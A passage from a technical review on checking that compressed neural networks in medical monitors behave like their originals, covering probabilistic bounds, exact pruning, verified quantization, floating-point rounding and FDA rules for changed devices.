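| Bernstein | 0.021 | 0.743 | 0.236 |
| Direct calculation | 0 | 0.222 | 0.778 |

Both inequalities are very loose here, and Bernstein's is looser than Hoeffding's for U. With more inputs, a developer can calculate the distribution of the sum by adding one input at a time. Weng and colleagues describe this method and recommend it when there are few inputs. The method would probably have been feasible in SimCert's image experiments, which vary only 15 or 30 pixels.

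The advantage of Bernstein's inequality seems to come mainly from the assumption that noise is evenly spread, which gives it a third of the largest variance possible over the same range. If the linear formulas stay the same, this assumption can enlarge the radius by at most 73% (a factor of √3). Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to the low variance of compression errors, but small weight differences shrink the terms in both inequalities.

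SimCert's published theorem also sets M to the largest deviation of the whole sum, although for independent terms M is usually the largest deviation of any one term. The theorem is still valid, but much weaker. Suppose 2,048 EEG samples influence the output difference equally, and ε is five standard deviations above the average. The share of inputs whose output difference exceeds ε is then at most 0.0008% with the usual M, 1.6% with Hoeffding's inequality and 91% with the published theorem. For evenly spread noise, the published theorem can give a tighter limit than Hoeffding's inequality only when the guaranteed share is below about 86%. The gains reported at 99.99% therefore probably come from software that uses the usual M, or from noise with a smaller variance.

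### Results on aircraft and image networks

On the 45 aircraft networks of the ACAS Xu benchmark, Li and colleagues computed both a lower and an upper limit on the share of inputs within ε. Bernstein's inequality usually brought the two limits closer together than Hoeffding's, most consistently at the smallest ε, 0.01. For the image networks, they looked for the largest region in which at least 99.99% of inputs stay within ε. The radii below are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

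| Networks | ε | Worst case (NeuroDiff) | Hoeffding | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST), 3 layers of 1,024 | not given | – | 0.021 | 0.032 |
| Digits (MNIST), 4 layers of 1,024 | not given | – | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 1% pruned | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 5% pruned | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 10% pruned | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
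| Photographs (CIFAR-10), 15% pruned | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

When the guarantee must cover only 75% of inputs, the radius for the three-layer digit network grows from 0.032 to 0.083. For the photographs, excluding 0.01% of the region from the guarantee enlarges the radius by 9% to 20% over the worst-case proof. The paper's discussion gives the smallest gain as 15.7%, but its results show a gain of 8.7% for 1% pruning.

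The apparently large radii for photographs apply when only 30 of each image's 1,024 pixels can change, whereas every sample in a wearable monitor carries noise. The pruning was also mild, at 1% to 15%, and ε grew eightfold over that range. Li and colleagues reason that lighter pruning should meet a stricter limit. For a monitor, ε should depend on how far the margins are from the operating threshold, and heavier pruning doesn't increase that distance.

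The experiments leave out an obvious alternative: drawing random signals from the region and running both networks on them. If 30,000 signals all stay within ε, the share is at least 99.99% with 95% confidence. With about 207,000 signals, the risk of wrongly accepting a smaller share falls to one in a billion. For networks as small as the Swedish ones, this should take minutes at most. It also works for distilled students, which SimCert doesn't yet cover. SimCert's proof avoids the risk of an unlucky sample, but a one-in-a-billion risk seems worth accepting to avoid loose bounds.

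### Noise in medical signals

Li and colleagues tested no medical networks, and their assumption that input values are independent fits ECG and EEG badly. Neighbouring ECG samples are so alike that a program can often predict the next one by extending a straight line through the previous two. Bannajak, Theera-Umpon and Auephanwiriyakul (2023), in *Signal Acquisition-Independent Lossless Electrocardiogram Compression Using Adaptive Linear Prediction*, used prediction to compress MIT-BIH recordings losslessly to less than a third of their original size. *Modeling the Ongoing Dynamics of Short and Long-Range Temporal Correlations* found that the correlation between EEG samples fades slowly as the time between them grows. *Block Sparse Compressed Sensing of Electroencephalogram (EEG) Signals* also describes strong dependencies between channels.

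SimCert requires only the deviations from the recorded window to be independent of one another. Random noise in the electronics may come close to meeting this requirement. A loose electrode, slow drift or mains hum does not, because it shifts many neighbouring samples together. Differences between one heartbeat and the next are also smooth, so they don't meet it either.

Correlation between samples can greatly increase the share of signals whose output difference exceeds ε. Suppose each of the 320 samples in an ECG window can change the output difference by up to 0.01 in either direction, and ε is 1. If the samples vary independently, the difference exceeds ε for fewer than one signal in a million, by Hoeffding's inequality. If drift moves all the samples together, the difference can reach 3.2 and exceeds ε for 69% of signals.

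Measuring the share of inputs by volume hides this problem, because signals in which all 320 samples deviate in the same direction make up about one part in 10^96 of the region. A compressed copy could fail on every such signal and still meet a 99.99% guarantee.

Weng and colleagues give a formula for correlated noise that follows a bell curve. They choose the spread so that 99.7% of the noise lies within the region. If that holds for each sample separately, and the 320 samples are independent, about 58% of signals have at least one sample outside the region. The linear bounds may not hold for those signals, so the result is only an estimate. Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) derive sound limits even when the dependence between inputs is only partly known (*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*). But the computation required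 grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and they have not yet implemented the method.

It might be more practical to describe the noise by a few independent sources, such as the height of a drift and the strength of the hum. A linear layer in front of both networks could turn these into 320 correlated deviations. SimCert's assumption would then apply to the sources, but someone would still have to measure how the sources vary in patients.

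### Are rare failures acceptable?

Li and colleagues argue that worst-case proofs reject useful networks. One copy may exceed ε on 0.5% of inputs and another on 10%, but both fail a worst-case test. Rejecting an efficient copy over a negligible risk is wasteful, and engineers accept small risks in most other components. Knowing the share of inputs on which each copy exceeds ε also lets a developer rank copies that get the same pass-or-fail result.

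The argument is weaker for a monitor because the events that matter are also rare. A patient who has a one-minute seizure each day spends 0.07% of the day in seizure. A compressed copy could therefore miss every seizure and still meet a guarantee that it agrees with the original on 99.9% of windows.

SimCert avoids this problem because each of its guarantees covers a region around one recorded window, and the developer can choose windows from seizures. If the only variation is random sensor noise, a failure on 0.01% of the region is probably harmless, because the device reads several windows during most seizures and the noise is unlikely to cause enough failures to prevent the alarm. But failures among smooth deviations, such as a slightly slower seizure or a drifting electrode, can affect every window of the same seizure. For those signals, a worst-case proof over a small, realistic set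 of deviations seems more useful than a guarantee for a high share of a region that consists almost entirely of random noise.

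## Compression methods designed to keep or prove the original's behaviour

The proofs described so far are applied after the network has been compressed. If a proof fails, the developer learns that the copy may be wrong, but not how to compress the network differently. Some methods instead build a guarantee into the compression, by making only changes that preserve the original's behaviour or by checking each candidate before accepting it.

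### Removing neurons without changing the function

Some neurons contribute nothing that the rest of the network couldn't supply. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, always lie between 0 and 1, and a hidden neuron computes

ReLU(0.5x₁ − 0.2x₂ − 0.6).

The number in brackets is never above −0.1, so the neuron always outputs zero and the developer can delete it. Another neuron computes

v = ReLU(0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1).

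Here the number in brackets is never below 0.1, so the ReLU has no effect. If the seizure logit is 2v + 0.4w − 1, where w is a third neuron, replacing v by its formula gives

x₁ + 0.6x₂ + 0.4w − 0.8.

The logit is unchanged for every permitted input, and the network no longer needs v.

*Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) removes neurons by this kind of substitution. The substitution doesn't always save memory, because the logit now needs its own connections to x₁ and x₂. A neuron with n inputs that feeds two logits has n + 2 weights, and folding it into the logits creates 2n new ones. Other neurons removed from the layer can share these new connections, so the saving becomes substantial only when at least three are removed. *Linearity-based neural network compression* (2025) describes a similar method that connects a removed neuron's inputs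 directly to the next layer.

The hard part is finding such neurons, which *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Yu and colleagues, 2021) calls stable. A neuron is shown not to be stable by one input that switches it on and another that switches it off, but proving that it is stable requires ruling out every input that would switch it. The tool therefore first runs the training data through the network and rules out every neuron that is on for some inputs and off for others. A MILP solver then searches for inputs that switch the remaining candidates, ruling out those that do switch. Once it proves that no more such inputs exist, the candidates that are left are stable. On small colour photographs, this method was typically 183 times as fast as the best earlier one.

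The resulting guarantee covers every valid input, rather than only the region around one recording. For a monitor, that could mean every signal its converter can produce. No decision can change, so the sensitivity, false alarms and detection delay measured for the original also apply to the compressed network.

How much this method can remove depends on how the developer trained the original. Serra and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. They could then remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from digit-recognition networks that were as accurate as those trained without the penalty. From networks trained on photographs, they removed up to 56% of the connections. Without the penalty, they could remove almost nothing. Their largest networks had five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800, and they stopped enlarging them once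 most runs took more than three hours.

When magnitude pruning deleted the same number of connections, it kept 18% of those that the exact method had removed without any effect.

EEG and ECG networks may have fewer stable neurons than digit networks, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 while voltages can be positive or negative. If every sample can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, a neuron in the first layer is stable only if the size of its offset is at least the sum of its absolute weights. Few trained filters are likely to meet that condition. Excluding physiologically impossible signals would help, for example by limiting how far neighbouring ECG samples can differ, but the guarantee would then not cover signals outside those limits, such as those from a loose electrode. Serra and colleagues applied a similar restriction to digits, limiting total brightness to the range seen in the data,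 and the search became faster in about 70% of cases.

A quicker option is to skip the proof and treat a neuron as stable if it never changed state on the training data. About 1% of these neurons did change state on the test images. For a monitor, the time saved doesn't seem worth the risk, because a neuron wrongly treated as stable could be one that responds only to a rare rhythm.

### A separate network for each range of inputs

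On the 45 aircraft networks, Lahav and Katz could remove only 4.2% of the neurons without changing the outputs. They then divided the possible inputs into 32,768 ranges and simplified a separate copy of the network for each. Within a narrow range, most ReLUs are either always on or always off, so the tool could remove more neurons, an average of 82.5% in a sample of 50 ranges.

The device would choose the copy that matches the current input, so each decision would take less computation. But at that rate, the 32,768 copies together would have over 5,000 times as many neurons as the original, too many for a microcontroller with 256 kB of memory. Dividing up the 2,048 inputs of an EEG network would be infeasible in any case.

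Some of the 82.5% came from a weaker requirement, under which a removal may change the logits but not the class. Lahav and Katz accept a fall in confidence from 80% to 60%. With an operating threshold of 0.7, that fall would cause a missed seizure. To prevent this, the developer would first have to build the threshold into the seizure logit, as for same-class equivalence.

### Merging neurons

Two neurons can also be redundant because one duplicates the other on a different scale. Suppose that

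s₁ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.1) and s₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 1.2x₂ + 0.3).

Every number in s₂ is three times its counterpart in s₁. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so s₂ is always 3s₁. If the next layer uses 0.5s₁ + 0.7s₂, the developer can delete s₂ and use 2.6s₁ instead.

Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, derive this rule from lumpability, a way of merging equivalent states in models of random processes. The rule holds for every input, needs no data, and takes time proportional to the number of connections. However, it applies only to neurons that are exact multiples of one another, which trained neurons hardly ever are.

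To test the idea, Ressi and colleagues therefore built redundancy into one layer of a digit-recognition network. They replaced the weights of 112 of its 128 neurons with combinations of the other 16 neurons' weights, and kept all the weights positive. Removing the 112 neurons reduced the network from 205,856 to 116,144 parameters with no loss. When they allowed weights of either sign, performance deteriorated quickly, because a ReLU applied to a sum no longer equals the sum of the separate ReLUs. The 44% reduction confirms the mathematics, but it is weak evidence of how far an ordinary network would shrink.

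A rewritten network that matches the original exactly on paper may also stop matching it once stored, because the device has to round the new weight of 2.6 like any other. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) therefore tests rewritten language models again after saving them. In that study, rearranging and rescaling one small model without changing its function saved only about 14 KB of a 208 MB compressed file, while allowing small changes in the output saved between 6% and 21%. At the 6% setting, the model's most likely next word changed at 2.7% of positions in a test text.

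### Searching for the fewest bits

Quantization nearly always changes the function, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to settle for keeping the decisions. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, choose the number of bits for each layer in a loop:

1. The developer supplies some example inputs and a permitted range of bits per layer, which was 2 to 52 in the experiments.
2. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best, looks for the smallest total number of bits at which the quantized network gives the original's class on every example.
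3. A verifier searches the regions around a few chosen inputs for a point where the quantized network gives a different class.
4. If the verifier finds one, the tool adds this counterexample to the examples and returns to step 2, where the search will usually need more bits. If the verifier proves that none exists, the tool stops.

In a seizure monitor, a counterexample might be a slightly noisy recording of a seizure that the quantized network misses. The next candidate network would have to detect that seizure.

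All 12 completed runs succeeded with the first candidate, so the experiments never used the feedback that the method is named after. The five aircraft networks needed between 5 and 14 bits per layer, and each had at least one layer above 8 bits. A microcontroller would typically store such a layer in 16 bits, which loses part of the saving. For digits, the tool finished only when at most 10 of the 784 pixels could change, and both runs in which all the pixels could change timed out.

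The guarantee also covers only the input regions that were checked. Matos and colleagues checked one region per class. A network that classifies iris flowers fell from 93.3% to 83.3% accuracy even though all three of its proofs succeeded, because the flowers whose classification changed lay outside the three regions. On one digit network, *CEG4N* lost 5.3 percentage points of accuracy, while an ordinary quantization method without any guarantee lost 0.7. The proofs assume that only the weights are rounded, so they wouldn't cover a device that computes with integer activations.

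The journal version, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (2023), reports up to 163% better accuracy than other techniques. Ratios like this can be large mainly because the competing method did badly. In the 2022 experiments, the competing method's accuracy on the iris data was only 23%. Matos developed the subject further in a doctoral thesis, *An automated method for neural network quantization refinement* (2025).

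### Retraining until the outputs are close

A developer can also retrain the compressed network at a fixed size instead of using more bits. *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method. It joins the original and compressed networks into one network that outputs the difference between their outputs, then computes how large this difference can become in a region around an image. If the difference exceeds a target, the method retrains the compressed network and computes the difference again, for up to ten rounds.

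Mo and colleagues found that training directly on the original's outputs tends to overfit, so they move the training targets in small steps:

new target = compressed output + (largest difference / α).

If the largest difference is 0.6 and α = 10, the target for that output is 0.06 higher than its current value. There is good reason to keep the steps small, because the formula applies the worst-case difference to every training example, including those on which the networks already agree.

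The repair method was tested on a digit-recognition network with 218,058 parameters. Quantization shrank the network from 855 to 226 KB but lowered its accuracy from 98% to 91%, and the repair restored it to 98%. For inputs close to ten randomly chosen images, the repair also reduced the average difference between the original and quantized networks' outputs to between 11% and 28% of its previous value.

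A loss of seven points is unusually large for a fourfold reduction, so the quantized network may have needed more training. A comparison with the same amount of ordinary retraining would show whether it did, but the experiment doesn't include one. The experiment also measures only how close the outputs are, so a developer would still need the 2ε rule to show that the decisions match. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses this rule in an unusual direction, proving that a small pruned network is robust and transferring the result to the original.

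### Sparse networks that are easier to verify

Baninajjar and colleagues designed the method in *VNN* with medical monitors in mind and tested it on EEG and ECG. It takes a trained network and a validation set of labelled windows, and makes the weights sparse one layer at a time. For each layer, a linear program minimizes the sum of the absolute weights and offsets under three conditions, which must hold for every validation window:

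- Every ReLU stays on or off as before, which keeps the program linear.
- No neuron in the layer changes its output by more than a chosen tolerance.
- The network still chooses the same class, if desired by a minimum margin.

Minimizing this sum sets many weights to exactly zero. It also tightens the bounds that verifiers compute. If every input to a neuron can move by up to δ, the number that enters its ReLU can move by at most

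δ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The program therefore reduces the quantity that widens the bounds. Narrower ranges leave fewer ReLUs undecided and tighten the relaxation for those that remain undecided.

In the medical experiments the tolerance was zero, so the sparse network had to reproduce the original's outputs exactly on the validation windows. The weights can still change, because a neuron can have far more weights than there are windows. Suppose a neuron computes 0.5a + 0.5b, and the only validation window has a = 2 and b = 1, so the output is 1.5. Replacing the weights with 0.75 and 0 gives the same output and lowers their sum from 1 to 0.75. But on a new window with a = 1 and b = 2, the original gives 1.5 and the sparse version gives 0.75.

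That helps to explain why accuracy changed on the test windows:

| Network | EEG accuracy | ECG accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| Magnitude pruning | 84.1% | 90.7% |
| *VNN* | 82.5% | 92.0% |

The sparse EEG networks were about 40% sparser than the pruned ones. When Baninajjar and colleagues pruned by magnitude to a similar sparsity, EEG accuracy fell to 68.4%.

Verifiers could prove robustness for up to 24 times as many EEG windows and up to 34 times as many ECG windows with the compressed networks as with the originals. Compared with magnitude-pruned networks, the ratios were up to 19 and 27. Such ratios are largest where the other network has hardly any provable windows. For one digit network, the share of images proved robust rose from 0.5% to 22% at one value of δ, a ratio of 44, but the 0.5% was a single image. At half that δ, the share rose from 22.5% to 80%,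 which is arguably a more useful improvement even though the ratio is under 4.

Making a network sparse can increase its robustness as well as make that robustness easier to prove. An exact verifier checked a small digit-recognition network and its sparse version on 1,800 pairs of an image and a wrong class. In 269 pairs the sparse version was robust and the original was not, and the reverse never happened.

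However, a robust network can be consistently wrong. A network with only zero weights and an offset that favours "no seizure" would be perfectly robust on every region but would never detect a seizure. The only guarantee *VNN* gives about decisions is that they stay the same on the validation windows (about 50 per EEG patient). The drop in EEG accuracy means that, on average, the decisions on at least 3.2% of test windows changed from correct to wrong. Comparing the sparse network with its original still requires a separate proof, such as local implication.

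A developer could make the same guarantee more useful by putting every recorded seizure into the validation set. The sparse network would then have to detect every recorded seizure window that the original detects. Those seizures could no longer serve as test data, which is a drawback when a patient has only a few.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Size saved | Guarantee | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
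| Serra and colleagues | Up to 56% of connections, with a training penalty | Same outputs for every valid input | Digits and photographs, up to 5 layers of 100 or 2 of 800 neurons |
| Lahav and Katz, without dividing the inputs | 4.2% of neurons | Same outputs for every valid input | Aircraft, 300 hidden neurons |
| Ressi and colleagues | 44% of parameters, with built-in redundancy | Same outputs for every input | Digits and house prices, up to about 206,000 parameters |
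| *CEG4N* | Weights of 2 to 14 bits | Same class near one example per class | Flowers, seeds, aircraft and digits, up to 300 hidden neurons |
| Mo and colleagues | 74% of file size | Bounded output difference near ten images | Digits, about 218,000 parameters |
| *VNN* | More zero weights than magnitude pruning | Same class on the validation windows | Digits, EEG and ECG, up to 6 layers of 500 neurons |

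A developer could also combine these methods for a small seizure or arrhythmia network by training the original with a penalty on its weights, validating it, removing the stable neurons exactly, and only then rounding to 8 bits. Removing the neurons adds no error in exact arithmetic, so a differential proof would have to cover only the rounding. That proof would also be easier than one for the full network, because fewer neurons remain.

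## From the checked model to an approved device

Removing stable neurons leaves a network's outputs unchanged in exact arithmetic, but chips round numbers, so the compressed network's outputs may still differ from the original's. A monitor also filters the signal before the network receives it and applies an alarm rule to the network's output, so a proof about the network covers only part of the device. Regulators assess the whole device, and a developer who compresses a network after approval may need their permission to sell the modified device.

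### Rounding on the chip

Most of the verifiers described so far treat weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Software usually runs networks in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (*No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025) stress that the order of additions depends on the hardware and software, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs for the same input.

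Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such small differences to cause wrong decisions. They darkened an image until a verifier could only just prove that no small disturbance would change its class. They then took the disturbed image closest to another class, among those the proof covered, and kept adding random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel. Eventually rounding errors changed its class, which the verifier had ruled out. They had to search separately for each of the five convolution routines they tested, because each one rounds differently.

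How much does this matter when nobody is looking for trouble? Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes a number L, the most that the margin can change per unit of distance, and accepts an input if

margin > L·δ.

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, not the largest change at any one sample. L usually overstates a network's sensitivity, so one might expect the slack to absorb the rounding. A deliberate search still found false certificates for all three image networks, though only at very small radii:

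| Number format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |
| 32-bit | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 16-bit | 0.0004 to 0.009 |

A search around ordinary test images found no false certificates for the 32-bit networks at their usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, so rounding seems a minor worry for a normally trained network in that format. It may matter more in 16-bit floating point. The smallest region in the Swedish EEG experiments allows each of 2,048 samples to change by 0.0001, for a total distance of up to 0.0001·√2048, or about 0.0045. That is within the range at which the 16-bit image networks produced false certificates.

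Large numbers that cancel each other make rounding errors worse. Murray added an offset of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit numbers near one million are about 0.06 apart, so rounding erases part of the small signal on top of the offset. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the standard radius that the network classified differently. A similar change to a network for photographs produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

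Szász and colleagues built networks to malfunction only when a processor does its arithmetic in a particular order or at a particular precision, and every verifier they tested missed the problem. An honest developer wouldn't build such a network on purpose, but might unknowingly license one from someone else.

Murray compensates for rounding error by bounding it separately and requiring a larger margin. The same method works for ε-similarity. Suppose compression moves each logit by at most 0.150 and the chip's rounding moves it by at most another 0.002. The total shift is then at most 0.152, which is below the limit of about 0.155 for a seizure with a margin of 1.7 and a probability threshold of 0.8.

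Jia and Rinard mention integer arithmetic as another solution, as do Szász and colleagues. Integers add up to the same total in any order unless the total exceeds the range the chip can store. Tegon and colleagues took this approach in FEMBA's software. The chip adds 8-bit products in 32-bit totals to prevent overflow, runs the step-by-step part of the network in 16-bit fixed point, and looks up exponentials in a precomputed table. A program generates the chip's code directly from the trained network, so that the chip's outputs can match those of the reference version on a computer bit for bit.

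If the chip and the model on the computer produce the same raw outputs, every test on the computer also holds for the chip. So does a proof that models integer activations, as QEBVerif's proofs do. Developers can check for a match by replaying recordings on both and comparing the raw outputs. This check is stricter than comparing accuracy and would reveal changed decisions like those between the simulator and the chip in *ArrythML*.

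Verifying the device's code directly is still unreliable. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, including whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one verdict in five was wrong and most programs got no verdict. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call this mismatch between model and code the implementation gap. Verifiers have improved since 2023, but the gap still looks easier to avoid with bit-exact integers than to close with today's tools.

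### Signals outside the region

Noise in a moving patient's recording is much larger than the regions the proofs cover. In the defibrillator study, *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR* (Lim, Hicks and colleagues, 2026), a typical ECG in the test set had a standard deviation of 0.28 millivolts. A chest-compression artifact of equal power therefore moves samples by about 0.28 millivolts. If the Swedish ECG values are in millivolts, that is more than 50 times the smallest δ in those experiments.

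A larger δ would not solve this, because the region around a flat line would then include rhythms that need a shock. A better region would follow the shape of real disturbances. A developer could record an artifact, such as the trace of an electrode that slides on the skin, and let the verifier vary only its strength:

signal = recorded ECG + a · recorded artifact, with a between 0 and 1.

This region has one free number instead of 320, so splitting it into pieces is practical again. It still covers only recorded artifacts. A lead that comes off entirely may produce a flat trace or drive the converter to its limit, and each case needs its own test.

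New patients are harder to describe with a formula. In the defibrillator study, 113 of the 392 people whose rhythm did not need a shock had a type of rhythm not listed in the training data. Lim and colleagues scored these people separately, which is a sensible way to test a network on unfamiliar rhythms. A proof about signals close to the training recordings would not have shown how the network handles them.

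Showing that a compressed network matches the original also carries over any weakness in the evidence for the original. Silva and colleagues point out that the American standard for testing arrhythmia algorithms doesn't specify how to divide data between training and testing, so many studies put beats from the same patient in both. If this inflated the original's measured sensitivity, a perfect copy will fall short of that measurement in new patients by as much as the original would.

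### Before and after the network

Developers usually state δ for the numbers that enter the network, but noise arises at the electrodes, and a filter between the electrodes and the network can enlarge it. A filter computes a weighted sum of neighbouring samples, so, like a neuron, it can multiply an error by up to the sum of the absolute values of its weights. With weights of −0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, an error of 5 microvolts at the electrode can become 7 microvolts at the network's input.

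Rescaling can have a much larger effect. FEMBA's software subtracts each channel's lower quartile and divides by the distance between its lower and upper quartiles. If the quartiles are −5 and 5 microvolts, a sample of 20 microvolts becomes 2.5. If muscle noise elsewhere in the channel widens the quartiles to −10 and 10, the same sample becomes 1.5, even though the noise did not affect the sample itself. No region of realistic size around 2.5 contains 1.5.

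A filter that works well with one classifier can also harm the performance of another. Lim and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers used software that removes chest-compression artifacts, but replaced the commercial classifier behind it with a neural network. The software sometimes turned asystole into organized-looking waves. This hadn't been a problem for the old classifier, but with the new one, specificity fell for asystole and atrial flutter. A compressed network is also a new classifier behind an old filter, though it is usually much more like the one it replaces.

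The alarm rule is simple enough to include in a proof. If a device needs three positive windows out of five, the developer can guarantee the alarm by proving that the compressed network detects at least three of them. The timing of the windows is harder to cover, because a seizure can begin at any point within a window. With four-second windows at 256 samples per second, the device could divide the same seizure into windows in 1,024 ways. At 15 seconds per proof, checking them all would take more than four hours for each window of the seizure, which is feasible for a few important recordings but not for a whole collection.

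### When a compressed network needs new clearance

In the United States, makers of many monitors must submit a 510(k) to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the developer compresses the network before this submission, the original network has no official role, and the FDA compares the device containing the compressed network to the one on the market.

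Compressing the network in a device that already has clearance is a design change. Regulations require a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) gives advice on applying this rule. It isn't binding, but the FDA still lists it as final. It doesn't cover devices that need premarket approval, a separate route to market.

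Two kinds of change rarely need a new submission: those that only strengthen cybersecurity and those that only restore the device to its cleared specification. Compression is neither. The developer must then consider whether the change

- creates or alters a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control,
- requires new or different safeguards against such harm, or
- could significantly affect clinical performance.

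If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the change probably needs a new 510(k). None of the FDA's examples involves compression. In the closest one, a manufacturer improves the arrhythmia detection algorithm in an intensive-care monitor, which changes the algorithm's sensitivity and specificity. The FDA says the manufacturer should submit a new 510(k).

That example also shows that the FDA asks about significant effects in either direction, so a copy with many beneficial flips may need clearance as much as one with harmful flips. The type of compression may matter too. The FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm, such as the one that raises a monitor's alarms, may need a new 510(k) even if its performance claims stay the same. A distilled student keeps none of the original's weights, so it looks more like a rewrite than a rounded copy does. Switching compilers or hardware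 also calls for an assessment, which makes sense because the arithmetic can depend heavily on both.

If the developer's risk assessment shows that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the device needs a new 510(k) even if it passes every routine test. The FDA regards software failures as systematic, and where nobody can estimate the overall probability of harm, it wants the developer to judge the risk by the severity of the harm alone. A guarantee for 99.99% of an input region may therefore be of little use in the assessment unless the developer can show how often patients produce signals from the remaining 0.01%.

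The developer must compare each changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, not with the previous update. This requirement guards against bio-creep, the gradual decline described earlier, and is the closest these rules come to requiring equivalence with the original. But the comparison concerns safety and effectiveness, not individual outputs, so a copy could pass despite hundreds of harmless flips but should fail if it consistently misses one kind of seizure.

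Similarly, for devices in the highest risk class, Annex IX of the EU's Medical Device Regulation requires the body that certified the device to approve later changes that could affect its safety or performance.

### Asking for permission in advance

A manufacturer that expects to compress its network later can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and validating them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each.

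A predetermined change control plan is useful only if the manufacturer can keep to it. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the previous version of the FDA's guidance, recommends that the manufacturer define acceptance criteria in advance. Failing to meet them can count as a deviation from the plan, and a significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission. Selling the changed device without that submission could lead to seizure of the product or a court order. The manufacturer should also tell users in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance.

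A plan for a seizure monitor could include rounding the network to 8 bits, replaying all the validation recordings through the device, and accepting the rounded network only if it keeps every correct seizure alarm and adds no more than a stated number of false ones. These limits would supply the numerical margin that Singh found missing from claims about language models.

A developer could add a formal check to the criteria, but requiring a proof for every seizure window could block a good copy, because verifiers often fail to prove true properties. A safer plan would accept a larger test with added noise in place of a proof when the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample.

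### Performance standards

Technical standards for heart monitors and defibrillators set tests for the finished algorithm. EC57, the American standard for heartbeat classifiers, tests a detector against labelled heartbeats, not against an earlier version of itself.

Defibrillators have fixed performance targets, such as a specificity above 99% for normal rhythm. According to Lim and colleagues, the international standard IEC 60601-2-4 reproduces the American Heart Association's targets. Their 8-bit networks passed and failed the same targets as the originals. But a compressed network can meet a fixed target and still perform considerably worse than its original. Suppose the original has a specificity of 99.43% for normal rhythm and the compressed copy has 99.05%. Both pass, but the share of normal recordings that would lead to a wrong shock recommendation rises from 0.57% to 0.95%, an increase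 of two-thirds.

A copy can also fail the target when it is practically the same as the original, for example if it falls from 99.01% to 98.99%. So a developer who wants to know what compression changed has to compare the two networks in a separate test, even if the standard requires results only for the final device.

### A changed algorithm in a heart monitor

In May 2023, the FDA sent a warning letter to the maker of the Zio AT, a monitoring system with an ECG patch (*iRhythm Technologies, Inc*, 2023). The FDA had cleared the system for long-term monitoring of patients who were not in critical care. It objected that the company was promoting the system for high-risk patients and near real-time monitoring, and had changed the device without a new 510(k).

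One of these changes was an adjustment to an algorithm in September 2019, which the company had described as an improvement that would not significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA disagreed, reasoning that the change could affect the accuracy of arrhythmia detection and that a missed arrhythmia could leave a patient untreated. The company therefore needed a new 510(k) and clinical validation with data from patients who had used the device. The agency was applying its general advice on device changes, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017).

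Redactions hide exactly which algorithm the company adjusted, and nothing in the letter suggests that it had compressed a network. The case is still a warning for developers who do, because the company's own statement that outcomes would not change was not enough for the FDA. However, the company had adjusted the algorithm to change its performance, while a developer who compresses a network usually wants to keep performance the same. The letter doesn't show how the FDA would respond to a proof that no decision had changed.

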